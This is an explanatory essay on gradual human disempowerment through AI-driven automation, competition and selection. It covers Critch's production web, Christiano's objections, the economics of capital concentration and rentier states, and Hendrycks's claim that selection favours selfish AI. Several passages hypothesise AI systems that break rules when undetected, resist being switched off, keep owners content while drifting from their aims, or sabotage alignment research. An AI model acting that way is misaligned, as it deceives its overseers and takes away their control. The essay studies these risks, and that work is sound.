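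Then the company replaces the inventor with a program that searches for better designs, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The company stops making batteries for family cars and makes them for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies, which would build mines, roads and factories for each other. Economic statistics would show healthy growth, but Alexander calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

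Competition explains some of these steps better than others. A company that replaces its workers and managers saves their wages, and an automated fund saves its investors the fees of a human manager. But the battery company earns no more when its profits go to an algorithm instead of a pensioner, and it gains nothing by turning away a customer because she is human. So something else has to explain why people would no longer own the company or buy from it.

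### Loops that need no customers

One possible explanation is a closed loop in which one company makes mining robots from steel, another uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. The two companies can then grow by 20 per cent with each generation of robots, even if nobody else wants robots or steel. If each robot mines only enough for 9 tonnes, the loop shrinks unless somebody outside it pays to keep it going.

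Alexander doubts that such loops would form except by accident, like the one between the two booksellers' programs. The first companies have to sell to people because there are no other buyers. The next can sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, but nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. He thinks much the same is true of ownership. People funded the first companies, so even if those companies invest in others, the profits should eventually reach people, though he asks, "is this right?"

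Small errors could also add up over many layers of suppliers. Suppose a hundred layers separate a mine from shoppers, and each layer wastes 1 per cent of its effort on something the next layer doesn't need. Only 37 per cent of the mine's effort would then benefit shoppers. But the goods would be almost three times as expensive, so a less wasteful chain of suppliers could undercut this one. Competition should therefore remove errors that raise prices, as long as the final customers are people who care about price, but it would not remove activities that are profitable but useless. Alexander's example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in market signals.

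Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligence would come first. But if AI reached human level without a sudden leap beyond it, he thinks the economy would end up something like this.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells a more detailed story that begins with office software. Technology companies sell programs that advise managers, and managers find they can leave nearly all their work to the programs. Companies that don't use the software fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. One of these companies develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few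 years, most of these companies have replaced all their staff.

For a while people do well. The former employees get generous retirement packages, and goods are cheap and plentiful. But the automated companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors no longer have records they can follow. Lawyers find it hard to argue that the companies are harming anyone, because competition law is mainly about whether consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

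Critch then changes the order of events. In one version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand more reports from the companies. These stories end the same way, and he uses them to illustrate a robust agent-agnostic process, like the group walking to the restaurant. Competition leads each story to that ending, because if one company keeps its human managers, faster companies take its business and machines do a growing share of the work.

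The stories can't show that real economies behave like this, because Critch chose how each one would end. They illustrate his claim, but whether it is true depends on how strong the pressure to automate is. A reviewer found this pressure the least convincing part of the post, since large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may object to automation. Syverson's productivity figures support the reviewer, though inefficiency may only slow automation down.

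In Critch's fastest version, the companies are decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that hold digital money and make contracts without a human manager. Within about a year they are giving people free houses, and sometimes cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Nearly everyone is delighted. This version illustrates how customers can be satisfied without being in control. They get what they want at every stage before the last, but they can't infer from this what the organisations will do once they no longer need customers' goodwill.

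### Christiano's objection

In the comments under the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how the companies' owners would end up losing. If a company's AI systems pursue its shareholders' goals, the company will still automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, because that makes its shareholders richer. Competition can explain why the company produces and saves so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. An aligned company would pay them out or use them as the shareholders asked. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Its chief executive would tell the board if a disaster was coming into view.

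Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that a small shortfall can matter a great deal if it compounds. For example, 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero.

He gave the example of an automated chief executive that regularly checks with its board that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. The boards are in a multipolar trap, like the fish farmers with their filters. Each wishes that all of them would stop cutting back on meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach.

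Christiano was not persuaded. He considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners content while moving further from what they want. In his view, an aligned system could act quickly without supervision and still hand over what it held when its owners asked.

Christiano and Critch mean different things by alignment. Christiano means a system that keeps trying to do what its owners want when nobody is watching. Critch means one that is reliable enough for its owners to keep using, and he expects competition to determine how reliable that is. They disagree partly about whether errors accumulate or the system detects and corrects them. Their disagreement also depends on how much work it takes to check a system. A company loses little by continuing checks that a few people can do in two days, but the pressure to skip them is much stronger if each one takes as much work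 as training the system did.

Christiano's argument seems right as an objection to the original story. The companies' true objectives in that story are accidental products of training, so the AI systems are misaligned before competition affects them, and better alignment would prevent that version. The board example is harder to dismiss, because the directors know about the drift and accept it. But they could also ask their AI system to help negotiate an agreement with the other boards, and Critch doesn't fully explain why capable systems, all serving owners who want an agreement, would fail to find one.

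Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price without benefiting its shareholders. It might poison the town where a shareholder lives, or ruin another company in which she also owns shares. So an AI system can do what the board asks and still leave shareholders worse off. This happens with human managers too, and the usual remedies for externalities apply.

The two also disagreed about how quickly competition would change the economy. Critch expected companies whose only aim is to acquire more resources to outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99 per cent of their income and he saved 95 per cent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. His estimate of the loss seems too high, because if wealth grows at a rate proportional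 to the saving rate, he would lose a little under a third of his share.

### Capital after full automation

Whether differences in saving matter this much depends on how the economy uses capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else besides labour that helps to produce goods. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain that the inequality created by the saving of the rich has tended to correct itself. As capital accumulates, each extra machine earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Each worker becomes more valuable, so wages rise. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received only 20 to 40 per cent of national income.

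If robots can do all the work, a new machine no longer needs a worker to be useful, and the correction stops. Nearly all income then goes to owners. The owners who save most and invest best hold a growing share of the wealth, and eventually own nearly everything.

Trammell and Patel think today's economies still depend on labour. If machines could already multiply without it, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. There is therefore no sign yet of a loop like the one between steel and robots that is large enough to affect the whole economy. In Forethought's interview *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. Such a measure could give some warning.

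*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the view that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return, which would keep each person's share of the world's wealth constant. Shares would stay constant only if everyone also spent the same fraction of their wealth.

### An owner that never spends

Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with rich and poor people, but their reasoning applies to any owner. Suppose that investment funds with no human beneficiary start with 1 per cent of all capital. They earn 10 per cent a year and reinvest all of it. Human owners earn the same return but spend 3 points of it, so their capital grows by 7 per cent. After *t* years, the funds' share is

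0.01 × 1.10ᵗ / (0.01 × 1.10ᵗ + 0.99 × 1.07ᵗ)

This comes to about 4 per cent after 50 years and 14 per cent after 100. The funds own half of everything after about 166 years. The result depends heavily on how much people spend:

| Human spending, as a percentage of capital per year | Funds' share after 50 years | Years until the funds own half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 503 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 166 |
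| 5 | 9.4% | 99 |
| 10 | 54% | 48 |

The starting share matters much less. If the funds began with 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and people spent 3 percentage points, the funds would reach half after about 250 years.

In the example nobody cheats, no AI system has a bad goal and the funds are no better at investing than people are. The result matches that of the models of competing investors, where the most patient trader ends up with the wealth. A fund that never spends gains a growing share of the money, which also answers one of Alexander's doubts. He allowed that a philanthropist might set up an automated charity to pay for research in mathematics, but thought it would have little effect because it would hold perhaps 0.1 per cent of the money.

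The example probably exaggerates the speed, because people differ in how much they spend. If a tenth of the human-owned capital belonged to people who spent only 1 point a year, the funds would need about 250 years to catch up with those people alone. Human wealth would also have grown about 75,000-fold by the time the funds owned half of all capital. People would lose mainly in competition for things in fixed supply, such as land, and in political influence if influence follows wealth.

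A tax could stop the drift. In the main example, an annual levy of 2.7 per cent on the funds' capital would hold their share at 1 per cent. For inequality between people, Trammell and Patel propose a much broader tax on capital, one that is global and highly progressive. The economist Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that an economy with no use for labour is an extreme case, and that a tax on capital would hurt workers before the economy reached that point. Workers produce more, and so earn more, when they have more equipment. This objection is weaker against a levy on a few funds that benefit nobody, but if only one country taxed the funds, they might move abroad.

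### Who could create such a fund

Alexander's guess that people are always the ultimate shareholders is not quite right, because some organisations already have no human owners. Nobody owns the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. But the foundation differs from the funds in the example because people run it and it spends money on science, health care and other causes.

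A rich person could try to create a fund that only accumulates. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow untouched until all his male descendants then living had died. People feared that it would become vast, and in 1800 Parliament restricted such arrangements. The restriction did not apply to his will, but long lawsuits consumed much of the money before his heirs received it in the 1850s.

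The law has since become more permissive in some places. England removed most of its limits on accumulation in 2009, though not those for charities. Several American states let trusts last forever, and the Cayman Islands allow a trust to serve a purpose instead of a beneficiary. These places compete for the business of wealthy families, which gives them a reason to loosen the rules that would prevent such a fund.

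Requiring funds to spend is a stronger safeguard. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. If the funds in the example did that, their capital would grow by about 5 per cent a year while human owners' capital grew by 7 per cent, and the funds' share would fall from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent in 50 years.

### Whether an AI system can own property

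An AI system could not own any of this under present law, which generally treats software as property. In March 2025 an American appeals court refused copyright for a picture because the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had named his AI system as its only author. The judges reasoned that the copyright statute is written for authors who can own property, and a machine cannot own property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the European Commission never proposed such a law.

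A company can own property, however, and an AI system might control the company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern suggested in 2014 that a person could found a limited liability company, write an agreement that hands its decisions to a program, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for about 90 days, but Bayern argued that the founding agreement could override this rule. Courts seem unlikely to accept this argument. Corporate law also makes some forms of circular ownership harder. In Delaware, for example, shares in a company carry no votes if they belong to that company or to another company it controls.

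Digital currencies might make legal ownership less important, because whoever has the secret key to an account can spend the money in it. Alexander imagined an automated taxi service that took payment in Bitcoin and offered a reward to anyone who ran its software. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop the service. His essay also discussed the DAO, a real automated investment fund. A few weeks later, a hacker took tens of millions of dollars from it by exploiting an error in its code. Most users of the Ethereum network, which held the fund's money, then agreed to change the network's records and reverse the theft, so even property that existed only as code depended on people's willingness to recognise it.

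Lawmakers could also change the law deliberately. In 2024 the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that advanced AI systems should have rights to make contracts and hold property, because systems with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people. That may be true, but the ownership example shows a risk. An AI system has no children or retirement to pay for, so it could save nearly everything it earned. Lawmakers who granted these rights would need to decide at the same time how to tax the systems or limit their wealth.

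### Keeping the machines' trade separate

AI agents could do a large part of the world's trading without owning anything. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe how agents might bargain on behalf of their users. If two people's agents want the same holiday flat, one might let the other have it in exchange for a currency made for agents, then later spend that currency on something its user cares about more.

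Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, classify such economies by whether somebody designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect that, by default, nobody will design the machine economy and few barriers will separate it from the human one. A crash among trading agents could then spread to people's jobs and savings. A separate currency for the agents might contain the damage, especially if people supervised its exchange for ordinary money. In Critch's story, a separate currency has the opposite effect because it hides the companies' dealings from auditors. The currency's effect depends on whether people control the exchange and can read the records.

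Tomašev and colleagues also say that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents create value by dealing with people and ordinary businesses. This supports Alexander's view that nobody has a reason to build a closed loop. But the people who deal with agents won't necessarily all benefit. In preliminary studies, more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals, so people with weaker assistants could lose a little in each of thousands of transactions.

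No single company or government controls how separate the agents' economy is from the human one, because that depends on what all the others allow. If one bank made its customers' agents use a special currency while rival banks let agents spend ordinary money, customers who wanted quick deals would probably switch. To work, the restriction would have to apply to all the banks.

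## What happens when firms and states no longer need people

Only governments could impose such a restriction on every bank, and whether they would depends partly on why they serve people. Kulveit and colleagues use the term implicit alignment for institutions' tendency to serve people because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers or customers. They expect people to lose influence over the economy, the state and culture if AI takes over these roles one by one, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

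### Explicit control and implicit alignment

People also control institutions explicitly, by voting, owning shares or choosing what to buy. In a country whose government funds itself by taxing wages, voters can use this explicit control to demand hospitals. Even a dictator there would have a reason to build some, because sick people earn less and pay less tax. If machines came to produce the country's income, the dictator would lose that reason, though voters could still demand hospitals.

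Kulveit and colleagues expect explicit control, such as strikes and boycotts, to weaken as well, because much of it depends on the same need for people. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money to withhold. Most consumer spending, which makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, depends on wages.

Several pressures push firms to replace workers, even if nobody wants the overall result. Firms can copy an AI system quickly, while training a person takes years. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Students who expect a skill to lose its value have less reason to learn it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and a stronger reason to automate.

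States need people to carry out orders as well as to pay taxes. In Leipzig in October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces did not fire on them. Automated security forces might not hold back, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it started.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, which limits how much harm they can do. The Shakers, an American sect that forbids its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and has a handful today. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful one in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts about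 Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. People did much of the spreading, and the harm was slight.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a loss of influence is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore it. It also notes that dependence on machines does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, just as a city depends on its water engineers without being ruled by them.

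### How one loss leads to another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

A policy that solves an economic problem can also weaken citizens politically. Suppose AI ends most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. The government would no longer need revenue from its citizens' earnings, and they would have no taxes to withhold if it reduced their payments. The policy may still be the best one available, but it would make everyone's livelihood depend on the government's continued goodwill.

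Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, estimates how long such a process would take. In this account, officials respond to whatever crisis is most visible, leave more decisions to AI because it is faster, and then lose the expertise they would need to challenge those decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, the human capacity to govern decays past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions and rules that direct attention to important problems. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about any real government. The loss of expertise is more plausible than the timing, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also expects people to lose the skills they would need to take back control of automated infrastructure.

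### Taxes, armies and the vote

The historical case for implicit alignment draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers had to bargain with their subjects because wars required money and soldiers. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but had to recall it in 1640 to request taxes for a war against the Scots. Mass armies also gave ordinary people bargaining power. Britain roughly tripled its electorate in 1918, after millions of men without a vote had served or worked for the war. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

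In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi stressed that states also depend on taxpayers' willingness to pay. No state can afford to force every taxpayer to pay, so it has to keep most of them more or less willing.

This pattern has exceptions. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. A state's need for people can also lead it to tie them down. The Black Death of 1347–51 killed at least a third of Europe's population and left landlords everywhere short of workers. In England wages eventually rose and serfdom faded, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe bound their peasants more tightly to the land. People gain power from being needed by an institution only if they can refuse, alone or together.

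The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a different explanation, fear of revolution, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses their idea in a model where an elite gives the public just enough to make revolt not worth attempting. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income. A successful revolt would leave the public with 80, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If a revolt has an even chance of success, it is worth 40 to the public, so the elite must offer about 40. If automated policing cuts the chance to one in twenty, the elite only has to offer about 4.

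Promises made under threat of revolt are unreliable once the threat passes. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that elites extended the vote because it made such promises believable. That is a reason to hope the vote would outlast the conditions that produced it, and so far it has outlasted one of them, the need for conscripts. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in the early 1960s and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote from the men it no longer needed to conscript. Both kept taxing those men's wages, however, so nobody has yet seen whether the vote would also survive if states no longer needed that revenue. *Crisis without Collapse* concludes that concessions last only while people do the political work of defending them.

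### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Governments that get most of their income from a source like oil, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a state no longer needs its people. They can do without taxes, and so without much of the bargaining that taxes require, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

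*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose a government can spend $100 on a student's education, which will add $400 to what the student produces over a lifetime. If it taxes that output at 30 per cent, it gets back $120, so even a government that cares only about revenue would pay. If AI does the same work so cheaply that the education adds only $100, the government gets back $30 and loses $70. It would then pay only if it cared about the student or feared losing the parents' votes at the next election. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago argued that AI able to do all human work would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because a few rich companies would control it.

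How well this comparison works depends on whether oil weakens democracy, and political scientists disagree about that. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons may only reflect other differences between countries with oil and those without it. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases starting before the country had oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined these data and found that oil began to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies.

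If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is whether the money reaches the government without passing through its citizens. This complicates the case for taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison with rentier states but still recommends a tax on the use of AI. It recommends that legislators pass the tax early, while governments have a reason to care what citizens think.

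Norway is the usual counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that mineral-rich countries often have monarchs or oligarchs in charge and wide gaps in wealth, whereas Norway is a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. All Norwegian men and women could vote by 1913, more than fifty years before the country struck oil. Similarly, the rich democracies developing AI already have elections and courts. But democracies can still fail, as happened in Venezuela, which held competitive elections for four decades while living largely on oil and then lost them.

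The Norwegian state has also continued to need its citizens, most of whom work outside the oil industry and whose taxes still pay for much of what the government does. Norway's example therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large income from oil, but not what would happen to one whose citizens had no work to offer.

Qatar comes closer, but what happened there only partly fits the argument's prediction. Foreigners do about 95% of the jobs, and they have few rights and no vote. Qatari citizens, whose labour the economy could mostly do without, receive free health care and well-paid government posts. The rulers probably treat citizens better because they depend on their loyalty, whereas they can send a troublesome foreigner home. But Qataris have little say in how their country is run. The oil states are better evidence that people lose political influence when a government doesn't need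 their work than that they end up poor.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that people would keep their economic power because they own the capital and would receive the income from it. AI advisers could invest that income for them. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them. Competition between easily copied systems might also push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, leaving the systems nothing to save.

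Most people own little capital, and the post's author agrees that power could become extremely concentrated. But the people leading a few governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control. Truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to make a deal to prevent it. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by aligned AI systems is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Concentrated power would still fit one version of the claim about competition, in which owners choose goals that people collectively would reject.

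One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. This matters more to people who can't work, because they may starve if they lose their pension or savings and can't earn more. The post suggests giving everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns, so they wouldn't need new government payments every year. This would help, but a government could still confiscate the investments.

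Owning the right assets may also be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution, even though the landowners started with most of the wealth. One of Kulveit's co-authors remarked that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics answered that the same rules would shut out most AI systems, so the rules would shift wealth from some people to others, not from people to machines. That seems right, but the people shut out would still lose wealth.

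Legal power may also become a formality. Britain's tax office works in the King's name, but the King has no real say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Similarly, a government's AI systems might serve the institution, while its elected leaders approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead obeyed the leader personally, the leader could become a dictator. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and James II was overthrown. The example shows that a title can outlast the power it once carried, but people who hold real power usually notice when someone tries to take it.

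Truthful AI advisers may not help, because leaders already have access to good advice and often prefer bad advisers. The critical post itself describes a future in which customers choose AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. The complaints when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o make this demand for flattery plausible. Still, employees, investors and generals need accurate answers to do their jobs, and it may be hard to stop a system that is honest about everything else from giving those warnings.

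### Whether the story needs misaligned AI

The post concludes more broadly that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment rely either on misaligned AI or on a few people taking power from the rest. Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. One of the paper's authors said that the argument still works if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He conceded that it would fail if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

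Another author gave an example in which every system does as its owner asks. One owner accepts a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI system takes over his property and does as it pleases. If enough people accept such deals, those who refuse fall behind and feel pressure to accept one too. The critics would say that the owner could have left the property to a system that shared his values, but the author expects safe systems to perform worse than unsafe ones. If so, competition would lead people to use misaligned systems even if someone had invented aligned ones.

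The critics give another reason to doubt that AI systems would be only slightly misaligned. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. If these systems were good enough to help, the next ones would be better aligned and would help more. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. In a middle case, AI systems wouldn't seek power but would keep most of what they produce for their own purposes. The post calls this case coherent but not very likely.

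The critics seem right that all humans could lose control only if AI systems failed to serve their owners or the owners knowingly gave control away. But people's economic usefulness still matters. Even very bad governments have seldom killed most of their citizens, partly because they needed them. As one commenter put it, fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. If people were no longer needed, the same fault in an AI system or a government could do far more harm.

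Other objections question the argument's assumptions. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, since feedback that hardly works now can't be lost later. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad, given that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people, and the law continued to protect them.

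*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that the gradual scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the process. They leave out the possibility that people would resist their society's decline, as English textile workers did, for example, when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did when they smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The paper also predicts that countries will diverge, and that the European Union may be better able than the United States to absorb job losses.

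People will almost certainly resist being replaced by AI, but their success may depend on when they act. A strike can set the terms of replacement only if it happens before the workers are replaced. When the Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machines in the 1810s, the government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and the machines stayed. In 2023, American screenwriters stopped work for 148 days and won limits on the use of AI in their industry, when the studios could not replace them.

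### How much work AI has replaced

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the economic effects of AI so far as modest, and suggests that firms need time to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it. The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found no widespread displacement of workers in the United States. The clearest sign of change is among young workers. The study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

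This is a large gap for a small group. If these workers would otherwise hold one job in fifty, the shortfall is about 0.4 per cent of all jobs. The figure does not prove that AI caused the whole gap or show whether the young people found other work. Employment figures also do not measure how much influence workers have, since a manager who approves whatever a program recommends still counts as employed.

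Rising wages can also hide a decline in workers' influence over the economy. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, a technology that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. For example, if national income doubles from 100 to 200 while workers' share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, their pay rises from 60 to 80. They are better off, but their spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a path on which wages rise for a time, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

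Some models' conclusions are largely built into their assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people, and assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. The collapse of human power in the model follows directly from this definition and assumption. The definition also leaves out any power people have through ownership or voting.

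*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a more useful reason to doubt that the change would be steady. In its model, firms that mix people and machines can reduce their human share gradually, so unemployment rises slowly. But if an industry consists of all-human firms and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can put the human firms out of business all at once. Suppose human firms can make a product for $10 and machine firms can make it for $15. If the machine firms' cost falls to $11, nobody loses a job, but if it falls to $9.90, the human firms can no longer compete. The critics of Kulveit and colleagues expect a gradual process to leave people time to respond once they see it happening. In an industry like this one, the employment figures would show no change until the human firms were already closing.

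## Whether selection would make AI systems selfish

Companies that no longer need workers could still use AI systems that treat people well. The outcome depends on which systems spread and how quickly people correct the bad ones. Hendrycks expects the systems that spread to be selfish. His argument starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differential success.

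AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so they will use different systems. A new system resembles older ones if its developer copies their parameters, imitates their behaviour or reuses the same data and training methods. Customers then adopt some systems and drop others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Early ones such as Netscape died out, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

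Hendrycks next argues that an agent that will break the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never will. It can do everything the law-abiding agent does, and occasionally something more profitable. If three jobs in a hundred offer a chance to make an extra $1,000 by breaking a rule undetected, it earns $3,000 more over those hundred jobs. Hendrycks expects similar advantages for agents that seem more useful than they are, are awkward to switch off, or gain influence over the people who decide whether to keep them.

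But customers may care about what an agent is willing to do. Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution whether people want ruthless employees and research assistants, and said that he didn't. If an agent loses a $4,000 contract because of its reputation for cheating, and cheating earned it less than that, an honest agent would have done better. Being willing to cheat gives an agent more options, but they are an advantage only if customers don't notice or don't mind.

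### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour, not intent. An organism or an AI system is selfish if it acts in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke reaches its next host this way without planning to. By the same definition, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no concept of what a human is.

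This definition is very broad, since a spreadsheet that replaces clerks would arguably meet it. Selection could favour AI that is selfish in this sense without favouring deception or power-seeking, so the claim that it would favour those traits needs a separate argument.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich define selfishness more narrowly. They call an AI agent selfish to the extent that it has its own continued existence as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Both sides could be partly right under these definitions, because competition might spread systems that displace people without producing any that care about their own survival.

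### Why kindness might not evolve

Animals do often help each other, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms could make AI systems kind to people. One of them is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the relative has. Relatedness, r, is one half for full siblings. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sibling can have three more, it spreads its own genes, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1.

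The relatedness (r) between an AI system and a person is practically zero, since keeping people alive does not copy any of the system's information. Copies of the same model have an r of 1, so Hamilton's rule predicts that selection would favour copies that help each other. Hendrycks warns that people might suffer if AI systems came to favour their own kind.

Reciprocity can also sustain kindness. Vampire bats feed neighbours that found no blood that night, and may need the same favour later. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity between AI systems and people would work only as long as people have something to offer in return. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and that much more capable AI systems might have as little to gain from cooperating with people. He is more hopeful about incentives, building a conscience into AI systems, and cooperative systems that band together to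 restrain selfish ones.

Both mechanisms matter most for creatures that reproduce on their own. At present, an AI system spreads because people choose to run more copies of it, much as a farmer breeds from the cow that gives the most milk. This kind of selection doesn't require the chooser and the chosen to be related.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they consider those conditions minimal. Dogs under a breeder's care and bacteria in a hospital both meet them. To tell such cases apart, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", in which populations differ by degree along several dimensions, including how accurately parents pass on their features and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck.

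AI development is far from typical evolution on several of these dimensions. Engineers can redesign a system completely, while most mutations are small. Companies also borrow ideas from their rivals, so a new model can have features from many lineages. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people do the selecting and have some idea of what they want.

Domestication depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. Similarly, OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

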